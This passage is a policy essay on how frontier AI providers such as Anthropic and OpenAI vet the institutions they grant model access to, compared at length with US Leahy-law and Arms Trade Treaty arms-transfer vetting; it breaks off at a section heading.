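# Conditioning access to frontier AI models on how recipients govern themselves: lessons from arms-transfer vetting

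## What does it mean to condition access on how a customer governs itself?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its provider is the company that decides who may use it, usually the developer. Most customers get access by paying and accepting a usage policy. If a customer is a government or wants the model's strongest capabilities, the provider may also consider the laws that bind the customer, the courts or inspectors that can stop it, its past conduct, and how well it controls its own staff. Conditioning access on how a customer governs itself means using those facts to decide whether the customer gets the model, which version it gets, and with which safeguards.

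Providers have chosen among customers since at least GPT-3, a 2020 language model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes how OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines and let companies build on it only with approval. The choice of customers became more important in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software, which suggests how much harm a malicious user could do with it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements.

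### What a provider can see and take back

The importance of vetting depends on how the customer gets access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) describes a series of increasing access levels that ends in fully open release. Five forms of access matter for a provider judging institutions: the public product, the programming interface, trusted access, installation on a closed network, and downloadable weights.

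Whether customers use a public product, such as a chat application, or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests, the model stays on machines that the provider or a cloud partner runs. The provider can therefore count requests, keep logs, block answers and close accounts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting use already had a commercial basis. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain models. Some customers obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can still cut these customers off, but it has much less information for deciding whether to do so.

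Withdrawal can be very fast. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, Anthropic suspended them for every customer because it was difficult to separate foreign nationals from everyone else. However, The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some organisations kept Mythos. The speed also harmed honest customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction can hurt defenders and slow the patching of software.

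Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get. It is technically still hosted access, but the provider has switched off some of the blocking, so it relies more on vetting and logs. In its programme for security professionals, Anthropic requires data retention, with some exemptions, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw the access it has granted.

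On a closed network the provider's position is much weaker. The best public description comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War (the Defense Department). Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see the department's prompts. Software on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare was therefore "a purely contractual limit". This evidence came from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to stress its lack of control because it was answering a charge that it had a back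 door. The government did not rebut the evidence, though, and largely dropped the charge.

Classified work does not have to be this opaque. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety systems working and its security-cleared staff involved. That is a seller's account of its own contract, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater". Ansari gives a more general reason for caution, rating none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. When a government runs the model on its own network, the provider has to learn most of what it will know about the customer before handing it over.

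Providers have the least control over models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists the inability to monitor such models and the weaker power to revoke access among the reasons developers give for keeping components closed. Being able to run a model without the provider's involvement can also help legitimate users. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in, its security team turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model. A developer can still vet people before they download the weights, but it can't shut off their copies afterward.

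### Identity, purpose and governance

Discussions of vetting often run together three checks that answer different questions.

An identity check establishes who the applicant is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check with little purpose beyond this, in which the company uses the data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. A provider can use a genuine passport to rule out an impostor, but learns almost nothing from it about what the holder will do next.

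A purpose check covers what the applicant intends to do. "Know your customer", a routine that began in banking as a defence against money laundering, usually combines this with an identity check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the routine for large-scale computing and defines it as verifying "the identity and intent of clients". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have chip exporters collect documents about the end user and the intended use, then compare names with US sanctions and restricted-party lists. The lists add a little judgement about institutions, since some official had a reason for adding each name, but a badly governed agency passes if nobody has listed it.

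An institutional assessment judges a recipient's oversight, legal constraints, record and control over its own staff. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) included parts of such an assessment. It listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal and regulatory environment, the risk that someone could divert or compel access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. A later version (2026) omits that list. Anthropic has also acted on customers' affiliations, and says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

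In an invented example, a national police agency applies for a model to search seized phones in organised-crime cases. The agency is real, its officials prove who they are, and it sincerely intends to use the model for this lawful purpose. But the country's police statute lets officers open any phone without a warrant, the director answers only to the president, and no court may hear a complaint about a search. Six months later, officers are running journalists' phones through the same system. Nobody lied on the application and every search was legal, so the provider could have seen the danger only by finding out that nobody could stop the agency.

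Even in countries with working courts, a lawful use may not be a restrained one. The US Department of War wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Amodei objected that AI makes possible new kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote today's statutes. The department answered that a vendor should have no veto over it. Even if the department is right about who should decide, a limit to lawful uses protects a provider only as much as the underlying law does.

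A provider that assesses how an institution governs itself still needs its other checks. Someone with a stolen login can impersonate even a well-governed ministry, and a well-supervised agency can openly propose a use that the provider will not support.

### Misuse, diversion and compelled access

Misuse is harmful or forbidden use by the approved recipient itself, like the searches of journalists' phones. An institutional assessment is most directly relevant to misuse because many of the facts it needs exist before the provider approves access, such as whether courts can review the agency, whether anyone has punished past abuses, and whether an inspector can see the files. How well these facts predict later conduct is an empirical question, and it would be a mistake to assume they predict it well.

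Diversion occurs when a weapon, or access to a model, passes to someone who was not approved. A quartermaster might sell a crate of rifles, just as an employee might share a key to a hosted model or a customer might build a service that lets outsiders reach it. An assessment can reveal some warning signs, such as poor control of accounts or a vague answer about who the end customers are, but it would probably not predict a single bribed employee or a skilled intruder. Assessing approved institutions also does nothing about an attacker who uses a product on general sale, so there the provider has to rely on identity checks and monitoring. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of one such case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model against about thirty targets in late 2025.

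Compelled access is use that a state forces an approved recipient to allow. A telecoms company may have careful managers, clean audits and a sincere defensive purpose, and still have to open its account if the security service orders it to. To detect this risk, a provider has to examine the country's law as well as the company's conduct. Powers of compulsion are often in public statutes, so the provider has a fair chance of anticipating such an order, though secret practice and emergency decrees are harder to anticipate. The recipient can do little to fix the problem, because better internal rules do not cancel a legal order. A provider that takes the risk seriously will therefore sometimes refuse an applicant that has done nothing wrong.

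### Why compare this with arms transfers?

Arms exporters have long had to judge whether a government that wants a powerful tool for legitimate reasons will use it against the wrong people or let the wrong people get it. The buyers are mostly states, as in the hardest AI cases, and there is a long record of these judgements. The criteria are also public. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points to the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which gives states criteria for judging whether a transfer risks contributing to grave violations of human rights or the laws of war. Export controls can also cover unlisted goods because of their end use or end user, a distinction close to the one between a customer's purpose and the customer itself. Access to AI models has no equivalent. RUSI describes the standards as fragmented and ad hoc, and asks who sets the tiers, what published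 criteria they use, and what recourse those left out have.

The comparison is uneven, and it depends heavily on the form of access.

| Feature | Weapons | Access to models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocability | The seller can withhold parts and later deliveries, but the buyer keeps the weapon | The provider can end hosted access at once, but cannot recall downloaded weights or, in Anthropic's case, shut down a closed-network model | Only for closed networks and weights |
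| Logging | The seller seldom sees how the buyer uses the weapon | The provider can log hosted use, unless it has agreed to zero data retention | Mainly for closed networks and weights |
| Copying | Someone has to build each unit | Anyone who holds the weights can copy them for almost nothing; hosted customers never hold them | Poorly |
| General purpose | Most weapons have a narrow range of uses | One model can translate, write code and sift intercepted messages | Poorly |
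| Number of customers | Fewer than 200 governments and their forces, for major weapons | A few hundred organisations in a small programme, vastly more for public products | For small programmes and government contracts |
| Private seller | Companies sell, but governments license the export | The company usually decides, and governments sometimes step in | In part |

Installing a model on a closed network is the closest equivalent to delivering a weapon, and the provider's remaining means of pressure is also similar. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model in place and has to train a new one to replace it. A provider that loses confidence in a customer can therefore refuse to supply the next model, much as an arms exporter withholds spare parts, but the customer can keep using the model it has.

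The most awkward difference is probably that AI models are general-purpose. Control lists cover software that someone "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and a model sold for every kind of work often does not fit. SIPRI warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Government buyers also expect software to come without conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* gives the example of an agency with Microsoft Office, which need not worry whether it uses Excel to track weapons or pencils. A model provider therefore learns less from a statement of purpose than a missile exporter does, so the assessment of the institution matters more. Refusal also has wider effects, because a ministry that fails the assessment loses help with translation and paperwork along with any help with surveillance.

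An arms exporter is a state, usually judging a foreign buyer, but an AI company may be judging its own government, which can retaliate. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that, unless it dropped the limits on its models, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without them. He chose the designation. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but left the department free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, and that Anthropic was still fighting a second designation, under a different statute, in another court.

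## How do AI companies assess customer institutions now?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for who may use their most capable models, and those rules vary a lot by subject. For cybersecurity, the companies mostly check that an applicant is real, does security work and protects its accounts. For biology, OpenAI also asks how an institution deals with misconduct by its own staff. OpenAI's principles for national security and police work address most fully the harder question of whether anyone can hold the institution itself to account.

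### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme's original members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

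In describing the June expansion, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This measures how badly an organisation needs protection, but it doesn't distinguish a well-run power company from a badly run one, and the programme's security requirements only partly fill that gap. Choosing members this way made sense while they were mostly scanning their own code, but it told Anthropic little about how they would use a tool that can also find flaws in other people's code.

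Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need cybersecurity capabilities like those of Claude Mythos 5, far too many to pick by hand. One answer was to let customers benefit from the model without using it directly. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a user can prompt the model, and much lower when the user receives only a finished result, such as a patch. It therefore built Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning service and began working with security firms to build it into their tools. Customers who use the model this way probably need much less vetting, because they can't ask it for an attack.

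For customers who do need to prompt the model, Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models in October 2026, in three tiers. The programme had previously loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
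| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, and writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, and longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference remain off limits in every tier. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the highest tier, and keep access to current models without a new approval. The earliest members qualify largely because they run critical infrastructure, which would not be enough on its own to qualify a new applicant.

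### What an applicant has to show

Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and a description of its security work. The organisation must also attest to security controls that get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Customers must also replace their API keys, the credentials that let their software reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

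Nearly all of these controls guard against diversion, such as a thief using a stolen password or a former employee keeping a working key. The background checks come closest to assessing the institution, but they screen its employees rather than its leaders, so an agency that spies on journalists could meet every requirement.

An attestation is only the applicant's word, so for Red Team Access Anthropic also wants documents, preferably ones it can check in a public registry or certification directory. A firm that clients pay to test their defences can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team has to give evidence of the company's security programme, such as a current security certificate or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders to report flaws. The team also has to prove its skill and confirm that someone with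 authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic has a shorter list of requirements for government teams. They name the team and its leader, estimate its size, give the same confirmation about advance approval, and offer one proof of skill, such as a certification or a conference talk. Anthropic does not ask them for the separate evidence of a security programme, and it does not ask what law they work under, who inspects them, or whether they have ever broken the rules. Advance approval is a real form of control, but in a government agency the official who approves the test could be the one who wants the attack.

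Anthropic is stricter about passing access on. A security firm needs separate approval for every service it sells to clients, and in a managed service only the firm's own staff may prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers prompt the model themselves. The approval requirement addresses diversion when it is easiest to control, because the firm has to describe how a service runs before selling it.

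### Anthropic's reasons for refusal

The October version of the programme's rules gave five factors that might keep an organisation out, two of which are institutional. Two others cover purpose and identity, namely whether the organisation's main business is defensive security and whether Anthropic can confirm who it is. The fifth is that requirements rise with the tier, and the US government takes part in reviewing every organisation at the top tier.

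Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment, together with the risks of diversion and compelled access, and who ultimately benefits. It thinks capabilities are more likely to be passed on or repurposed if an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and it takes "a more cautious approach" to such cases without banning them. But a contractor for a closely supervised police force starts under the same caution as a contractor for a secret police, and Anthropic does not publish what either could show to overcome it.

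The later version of the rules omits these factors, so an applicant that read only that version would not learn that its country's laws or its client list might count against it.

Anthropic's rule on ownership is older and much blunter. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. That includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. Anthropic argues that this control exposes a firm to compelled access wherever it operates. It had also found restricted companies reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries.

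A rule like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute because a shareholding is a number, but it leads Anthropic to refuse some harmless companies without looking at anything they have done. Its application below the majority threshold is also unclear. The rule covers control through ownership in general, with majority ownership as one example, so Anthropic could presumably refuse a firm with a controlling 40 percent shareholder, but the rule includes no test for deciding such cases. It also doesn't cover a locally owned company in a supported country whose security services have sweeping powers. For that company, Anthropic would have to make the kind of judgement about legal environment that it listed in October.

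### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Daybreak, a suite of cybersecurity products with two tiers of trusted access. Daybreak Blue, the only tier individuals can apply for, makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for advanced attack testing and includes specialised cyber models, but the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

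OpenAI says it decides which applicants to approve based on identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The risk considerations could include how an institution governs itself, but OpenAI doesn't say what the term covers. It asks applicants mostly for practical information: their security capabilities, the work they want to do, the account they will use, and whatever it needs to verify them. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers are not allowed to resell their access or build it into anything their own customers use.

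Individuals, companies and governments apply to OpenAI separately. On the company form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI first asks whether the applicant is a government body or is working directly on behalf of one. This presumably helps OpenAI spot contractors that would otherwise look like ordinary businesses. Anthropic, which is cautious about firms with military and police clients, needs the same information.

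### OpenAI's National Security Principles

OpenAI published a much more ambitious set of tests on 8 July 2026. The company brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgement, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The resulting National Security Principles apply to police, military and intelligence work, and to contracts that OpenAI had already signed, including the one with the Department of War.

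The principles first address whom OpenAI should work with. OpenAI gives the United States special status as its home jurisdiction and expects to prioritize US allies, but says that alliance or partner status "is not enough on its own". It acknowledges that some important allies may not fit a framework based on democracy. For those countries it will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, human rights, meaningful oversight, the strength of law and accountability, and the risks of the particular deployment. Most of these criteria concern how the recipient governs itself.

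A partner that passes the eligibility test still faces limits on how it can use the models. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions or uses of force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law and its overseers. The hypothetical police agency, whose phone searches are legal but unchecked, shows how these limits differ from the eligibility test. OpenAI's ban on surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. The agency's searches are authorised, so until officers used them to retaliate against journalists, the ban would apply only if the searches counted as unconstrained. The eligibility test is easier to apply because the agency has no meaningful oversight, which would give OpenAI grounds to refuse it access before any searches took place.

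OpenAI's principles could justify either refusing or accepting an agency in a country with weak oversight. Where a country's oversight is underdeveloped, OpenAI writes that the framework may have to change before deployment is appropriate. But it also writes that in other cases "carefully structured engagement" could help an agency improve, even in sensitive settings where the company can see little of what the agency does. More firmly, it writes that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use, which would rule out the worst cases if the company applied it strictly. None of the tests has a minimum score, and OpenAI names no source of evidence for judging them, such as court records or human rights reports.

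OpenAI has similar discretion after approval. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership, or reconsider the partner's eligibility, in response to "sustained or systemic misalignment". Under that wording, a single serious abuse might not be enough to end the partnership, although OpenAI says it will not support a forbidden use by any partner.

OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law". The comparison is a little generous, because common-law courts publish their judgments, which lets a losing party cite an earlier case and ask for the same treatment. OpenAI plans to share its precedents inside the company, as far as its legal and security obligations allow. Around the time it published the principles, it announced cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. A plausible set of tests would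 admit all of them, so readers can infer little about OpenAI's reasoning from the list, and nothing about how it would treat an undemocratic ally.

### Every verified US government body

Two months later, OpenAI took a very different approach in the United States. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity would get Daybreak Blue, under an agreement that also cut prices. They still have to request Daybreak Red. A city water department and a county sheriff's office therefore qualify for Blue on the same basis. The only stated condition is an identity check, confirming that each is the government body it claims to be.

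There is a reasonable case for this. Local governments run water systems and emergency services that attackers target, and a long review of each government would delay help they need now. Blue also reduces refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and various earlier models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. The limits on use still apply to everyone.

OpenAI may also believe that American law and courts make it unnecessary to assess each US agency separately. This is harder to reconcile with its own principles, which cover law enforcement and call for meaningful oversight. Oversight of a federal department, with its inspector general and congressional committees, can be very different from oversight of a small sheriff's office. By approving every agency in advance, OpenAI gives up the chance to notice the difference. That probably matters little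 for patching software, but it would be a bad precedent for a tier that helped agencies investigate people.

### Biology

Governance matters more in biology because OpenAI has removed other protections. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life-sciences research model that the company trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, with no automated system blocking unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI relies on trusted access as the "primary safeguard". The model still refuses plainly malicious requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors use afterwards, but choosing the wrong customer would be more serious here than in a programme that kept its usual blocks.

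Perhaps for this reason, the criteria are the most concrete that either company applies to an institution's internal affairs. OpenAI's *Request access*, the original application form for GPT-Rosalind, requires clear processes for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. A separate programme loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for biologists. Its terms, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, give examples of such controls, including anonymous reporting channels, whistleblower mechanisms, regular reviews of who has access, and splitting sensitive duties between people. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and a false statement on the form is a material breach of contract. In a third scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company weighs "governance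 and safety indicators", including biosafety controls.

These criteria are good partly because an outsider could check them, for example by confirming that a named person is in charge. They work best against an employee who breaks the institution's rules. If the director of a state laboratory ordered the harmful work, a channel for reporting it to the director would not help. OpenAI's tests for a legitimate mission and public benefit are meant to catch that kind of applicant, but they rely on judging the applicant's purpose, which a dishonest director could misrepresent.

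OpenAI also assesses governments separately. It puts non-government applicants through business verification and compliance screening, and offers access to selected government bodies for approved work such as biodefence and public health. It can later require either kind of customer to fix "security or governance issues" or lose access to the model. This power is unusual among these programmes because it allows governance checks to continue after approval.

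OpenAI has since divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier is for everyday science, and customers need a further review to move up to the Research tier, which offers stronger models. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, in effect accepting less monitoring in return for more vetting. This is convenient for serious laboratories, but it means the company watches less closely where a vetting error would do the most damage.

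In August 2026, Anthropic was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Researchers can now apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program to use *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a model Anthropic otherwise withholds from the public. The model's product page invites applications but does not list the criteria.

### The cloud companies

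Anthropic decides who is accepted into the Cyber Verification Program, including among customers who buy access to Claude through Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. As sellers, those companies could in principle have a say over who gets Claude, but their customers apply to the program through Anthropic's portal, after linking their cloud accounts to it. On Google's agent platform, customers must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model.

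Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of automated safety warnings that the programme normally requires, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention. This follows the programme's rules but leaves Anthropic with less information about those customers than about most others. Anthropic plans to offer eligible organisations a system that automatically monitors records stored in their own infrastructure.

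Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues for computing providers to act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers in AI governance. In Anthropic's programme, the cloud companies keep some records and carry out some controls, while Anthropic does the verifying. Ansari also notes that everyday use is harder to check than model training. Customers who train models are large, identifiable organisations running long jobs, whereas everyday use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Approving an organisation once and limiting who may use its account makes the checking manageable, but the scheme then depends heavily on the original approval.

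### How the rules compare

| Programme or rule | What the company assesses | Evidence | Who decides | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Harm from an attack on the applicant; security | The company's own estimates; security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the US government | No appeal described |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program, including through cloud companies | Identity, security work, account security; in the October list, legal environment and end customers | Registration, attestations, certificates, proof of skill | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | General reasons in the October version; applicants may reapply after seven days |
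| Anthropic: ownership rule | Control from an unsupported country | Ownership structure | Anthropic | General reason published; no appeal described |
| OpenAI: Daybreak | Identity, trust, risk, intended use, value to defenders | Application and any further information | OpenAI | No appeal described |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue for US government | Whether the applicant is a government body | Verification | OpenAI, in advance for all | Every verified body gets approval |
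| OpenAI: National Security Principles | Democracy, rights, oversight, law, risk of the deployment | Not stated | OpenAI, through an internal process | Precedents stay inside the company |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Research purpose, internal governance, control of access | Application, verification, customer's statements | OpenAI | Instructions in the decision notice; support staff |

The published rules don't state how many applicants either company has refused, how much each factor counts, or who inside the company makes the final decision. Anthropic doesn't explain how it judges a country's laws, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it judges a country's democracy. The right to reapply after seven days helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it does little for a firm refused because of its country's surveillance law, especially if nobody has told the firm why it was refused.

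Some of this secrecy is defensible, since a detailed scoring guide would help a dishonest applicant write a better application. But a company could publish how many institutions it had turned down or cut off each year, sorted by broad reason, without helping anyone cheat. Outsiders could then see whether it had ever refused a government.

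## How do arms-exporting states assess a recipient?

Arms-exporting states have written down several things that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave out of their published rules, including what evidence counts against a recipient and how much risk is too much. When the United States gives military aid, it looks at what the receiving unit has already done, whereas European governments and the other parties to the Arms Trade Treaty try to predict what a recipient will do with a particular shipment. When a foreign government buys American weapons with its own money, US officials have far more discretion, and the policy that guides them has changed repeatedly.

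### The Leahy laws

Congress first tried to judge whole countries. In 1974 it passed Section 502B, which prohibits security assistance to any country with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 overview, *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance*, describes this rule as rarely if ever invoked. A former State Department official who oversaw vetting from 2013 wrote in the online law and policy journal Just Security that successive administrations thought it too vague and too broad.

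In the late 1990s Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored narrower restrictions. The Leahy laws bar aid to a particular unit of a foreign army or police force if US officials have credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights. One law covers State Department aid and the other Defense Department aid. Because the United States can deny aid to one battalion and keep helping the rest of an army, refusing is much easier than under Section 502B, which is probably why officials apply the Leahy laws at all. But as the former official pointed out, this means that little stops the United States from legally giving large amounts of aid to countries with poor human rights records, such as Egypt.

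Both laws apply only to "assistance", which the executive branch takes to mean support that the United States pays for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), officials do not apply them to weapons that foreign governments buy, whether from the US government or directly from a company. They do apply the State Department's law to Foreign Military Financing, which is American money for buying American weapons. A government can therefore buy training for a unit that the United States would refuse to train for free. The former official thought the wording of the law suggested that it covers sales, since it mentions the Arms Export Control Act, which governs them. The Leahy laws offer AI companies a useful, worked-out vetting procedure, but because most of those companies' customers pay, the laws are not much of a precedent for vetting them.

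### Leahy vetting, step by step

Vetting begins when a US programme or the recipient government proposes a unit for equipment, or a person for training. The former official thinks too many American agencies leave the choice entirely to the recipient. Staff at the US embassy enter the candidate's details into INVEST, the State Department's vetting database. In *Improving Implementation of the Department of Defense Leahy Law*, a RAND study for the Defense Department, McNerney, Blank and colleagues (2017) found that at one embassy about a quarter of the data from the partner country needed further investigation, in some cases because of a wrong name or date of birth.

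If the candidate is a person, vetters also have to check the person's unit. State treats the unit as the smallest part of a force that can command and discipline its own members. This is sensible because a commander at that level could have stopped or punished an abuse, but the check is easy to evade. The former official recalled that embassies sometimes listed candidates under a temporary unit such as a "Training Center", which hid the unit they came from.

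The embassy searches INVEST for earlier results, then its own consular, political and security files. State also advises it to consult the law enforcement and defence offices at the embassy, as well as local human rights groups, officials and journalists. Each embassy writes its own procedures, so the search varies from country to country. Under State's policy, a vetting result is valid for one year.

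For countries that the State Department considers to have no history of human rights abuse, the embassy makes the final decision. Germany, Poland, South Korea and Chile were on this fast track when McNerney and colleagues did their study. The fast track saves a lot of work by relying on a judgement about the whole country, although the vetting system is meant to judge units. OpenAI saves work in a similar way by approving every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue in advance, but a fast-track embassy still checks each candidate's record.

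Other cases go on to Washington, where the State Department's human rights bureau reviews them together with the bureau responsible for the region. Embassies must allow at least ten working days. Reviewers can approve, reject, suspend or cancel a case. They suspend it if the two bureaus cannot agree on whether the damaging information is credible or justifies a rejection. They cancel it for administrative reasons, such as when the embassy did not supply missing details before a course began. A suspended candidate can miss the course just as a rejected one does, even though nobody has made a finding against the unit. State did not always explain such outcomes properly to its embassies or to the partner government.

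Specialists make nearly all of these decisions. Just Security's *Israel and the Leahy Law*, written in 2024 by a former director of the vetting office, says that the office handled about 200,000 cases a year and that in seven and a half years no finding against a unit in those cases went above the director for a decision. This gives senior officials fewer chances to overturn findings against a favoured unit, although rejections are rare, at about 0.3 percent of cases a year from 2011 to 2015.

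### What counts as credible information

Congress deliberately set a low standard of proof. Until 2011 the State Department's law referred to "credible evidence". Congress changed this to "credible information" so that vetters would not need proof that a US court would admit. Under State's training guidance, vetters consider whether the information deserves enough confidence to base a decision on it. Congress has also barred officials from judging credibility solely by whether a source has criticised US policy. The former director defended the low standard by saying that it is hard to get information from victims and witnesses and that governments try to cover up misconduct.

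People who have worked with the standard disagree about how hard it is to meet in practice. The official who oversaw vetting from 2013 found it surprisingly hard, because when the departments or the White House's National Security Council were keen to train a candidate, they usually managed to find a flaw in the allegation or its source. Some of the officials whom McNerney and colleagues interviewed complained instead that vetters could take doubtful allegations at face value and taint whole units. Both may be right about different cases. The former official's complaint is more worrying, since it suggests that the standard rises when the US government most wants to work with a recipient.

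The information also has to concern particular acts. Vetters mainly look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance, and rape by someone using official authority. They generally don't count harm to civilians during fighting, even if credible outsiders have concluded that a force may have broken the laws of war. The vetting laws don't cover corruption, though the State Department can refuse a corrupt unit as a matter of policy. The department also doesn't hold people responsible for knowing about an abuse and doing nothing, although checking the whole unit usually catches those who were complicit.

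Leahy vetting therefore reveals very little about how an institution governs itself. The hypothetical police agency described earlier, which searches journalists' phones without a warrant, would pass because vetters do not look for that kind of violation. An unsupervised unit would also pass, as long as nobody had documented an abuse.

### Refusal, restoration and the Defense Department's version

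If the State Department bars a unit, it must tell the foreign government why and help it, as far as practicable, to bring those responsible to justice. It must also publish the names of barred units, unless the Secretary of State decides that publishing a particular name is not in the national security interest and justifies the decision to Congress.

A barred unit can get aid again if the Secretary finds that its government is "taking effective steps" to bring the responsible members to justice, and reports this to Congress. Neither department had reported such a case before 2014. The two departments then wrote a joint policy that defined effective steps and set up a process for assessing them. The policy sets no time limit on unpunished violations, so a unit could in principle remain ineligible long after everyone involved had left. According to the former director, State would normally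 reject a claim that a government had dealt with an extrajudicial killing if nobody had gone to prison. Many officials in the RAND study were reluctant to start the process because they thought it daunting. If nobody will help restore a unit's eligibility, its government has less reason to prosecute its own soldiers, and the laws do less to change behaviour.

The Defense Department's law allows more exceptions to the ban than the State Department's, although its condition for restoring aid sounds stricter, since the foreign government must have taken "all necessary corrective steps". The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances", or make an exception if the aid is necessary for disaster relief or for another humanitarian or national security emergency. In either case, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and report to Congress within 15 days. The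 State Department's law has no waiver, but Congress has exempted some aid programmes from the Leahy requirements, including the fund for Afghanistan's security forces.

### Aid whose final unit is unknown

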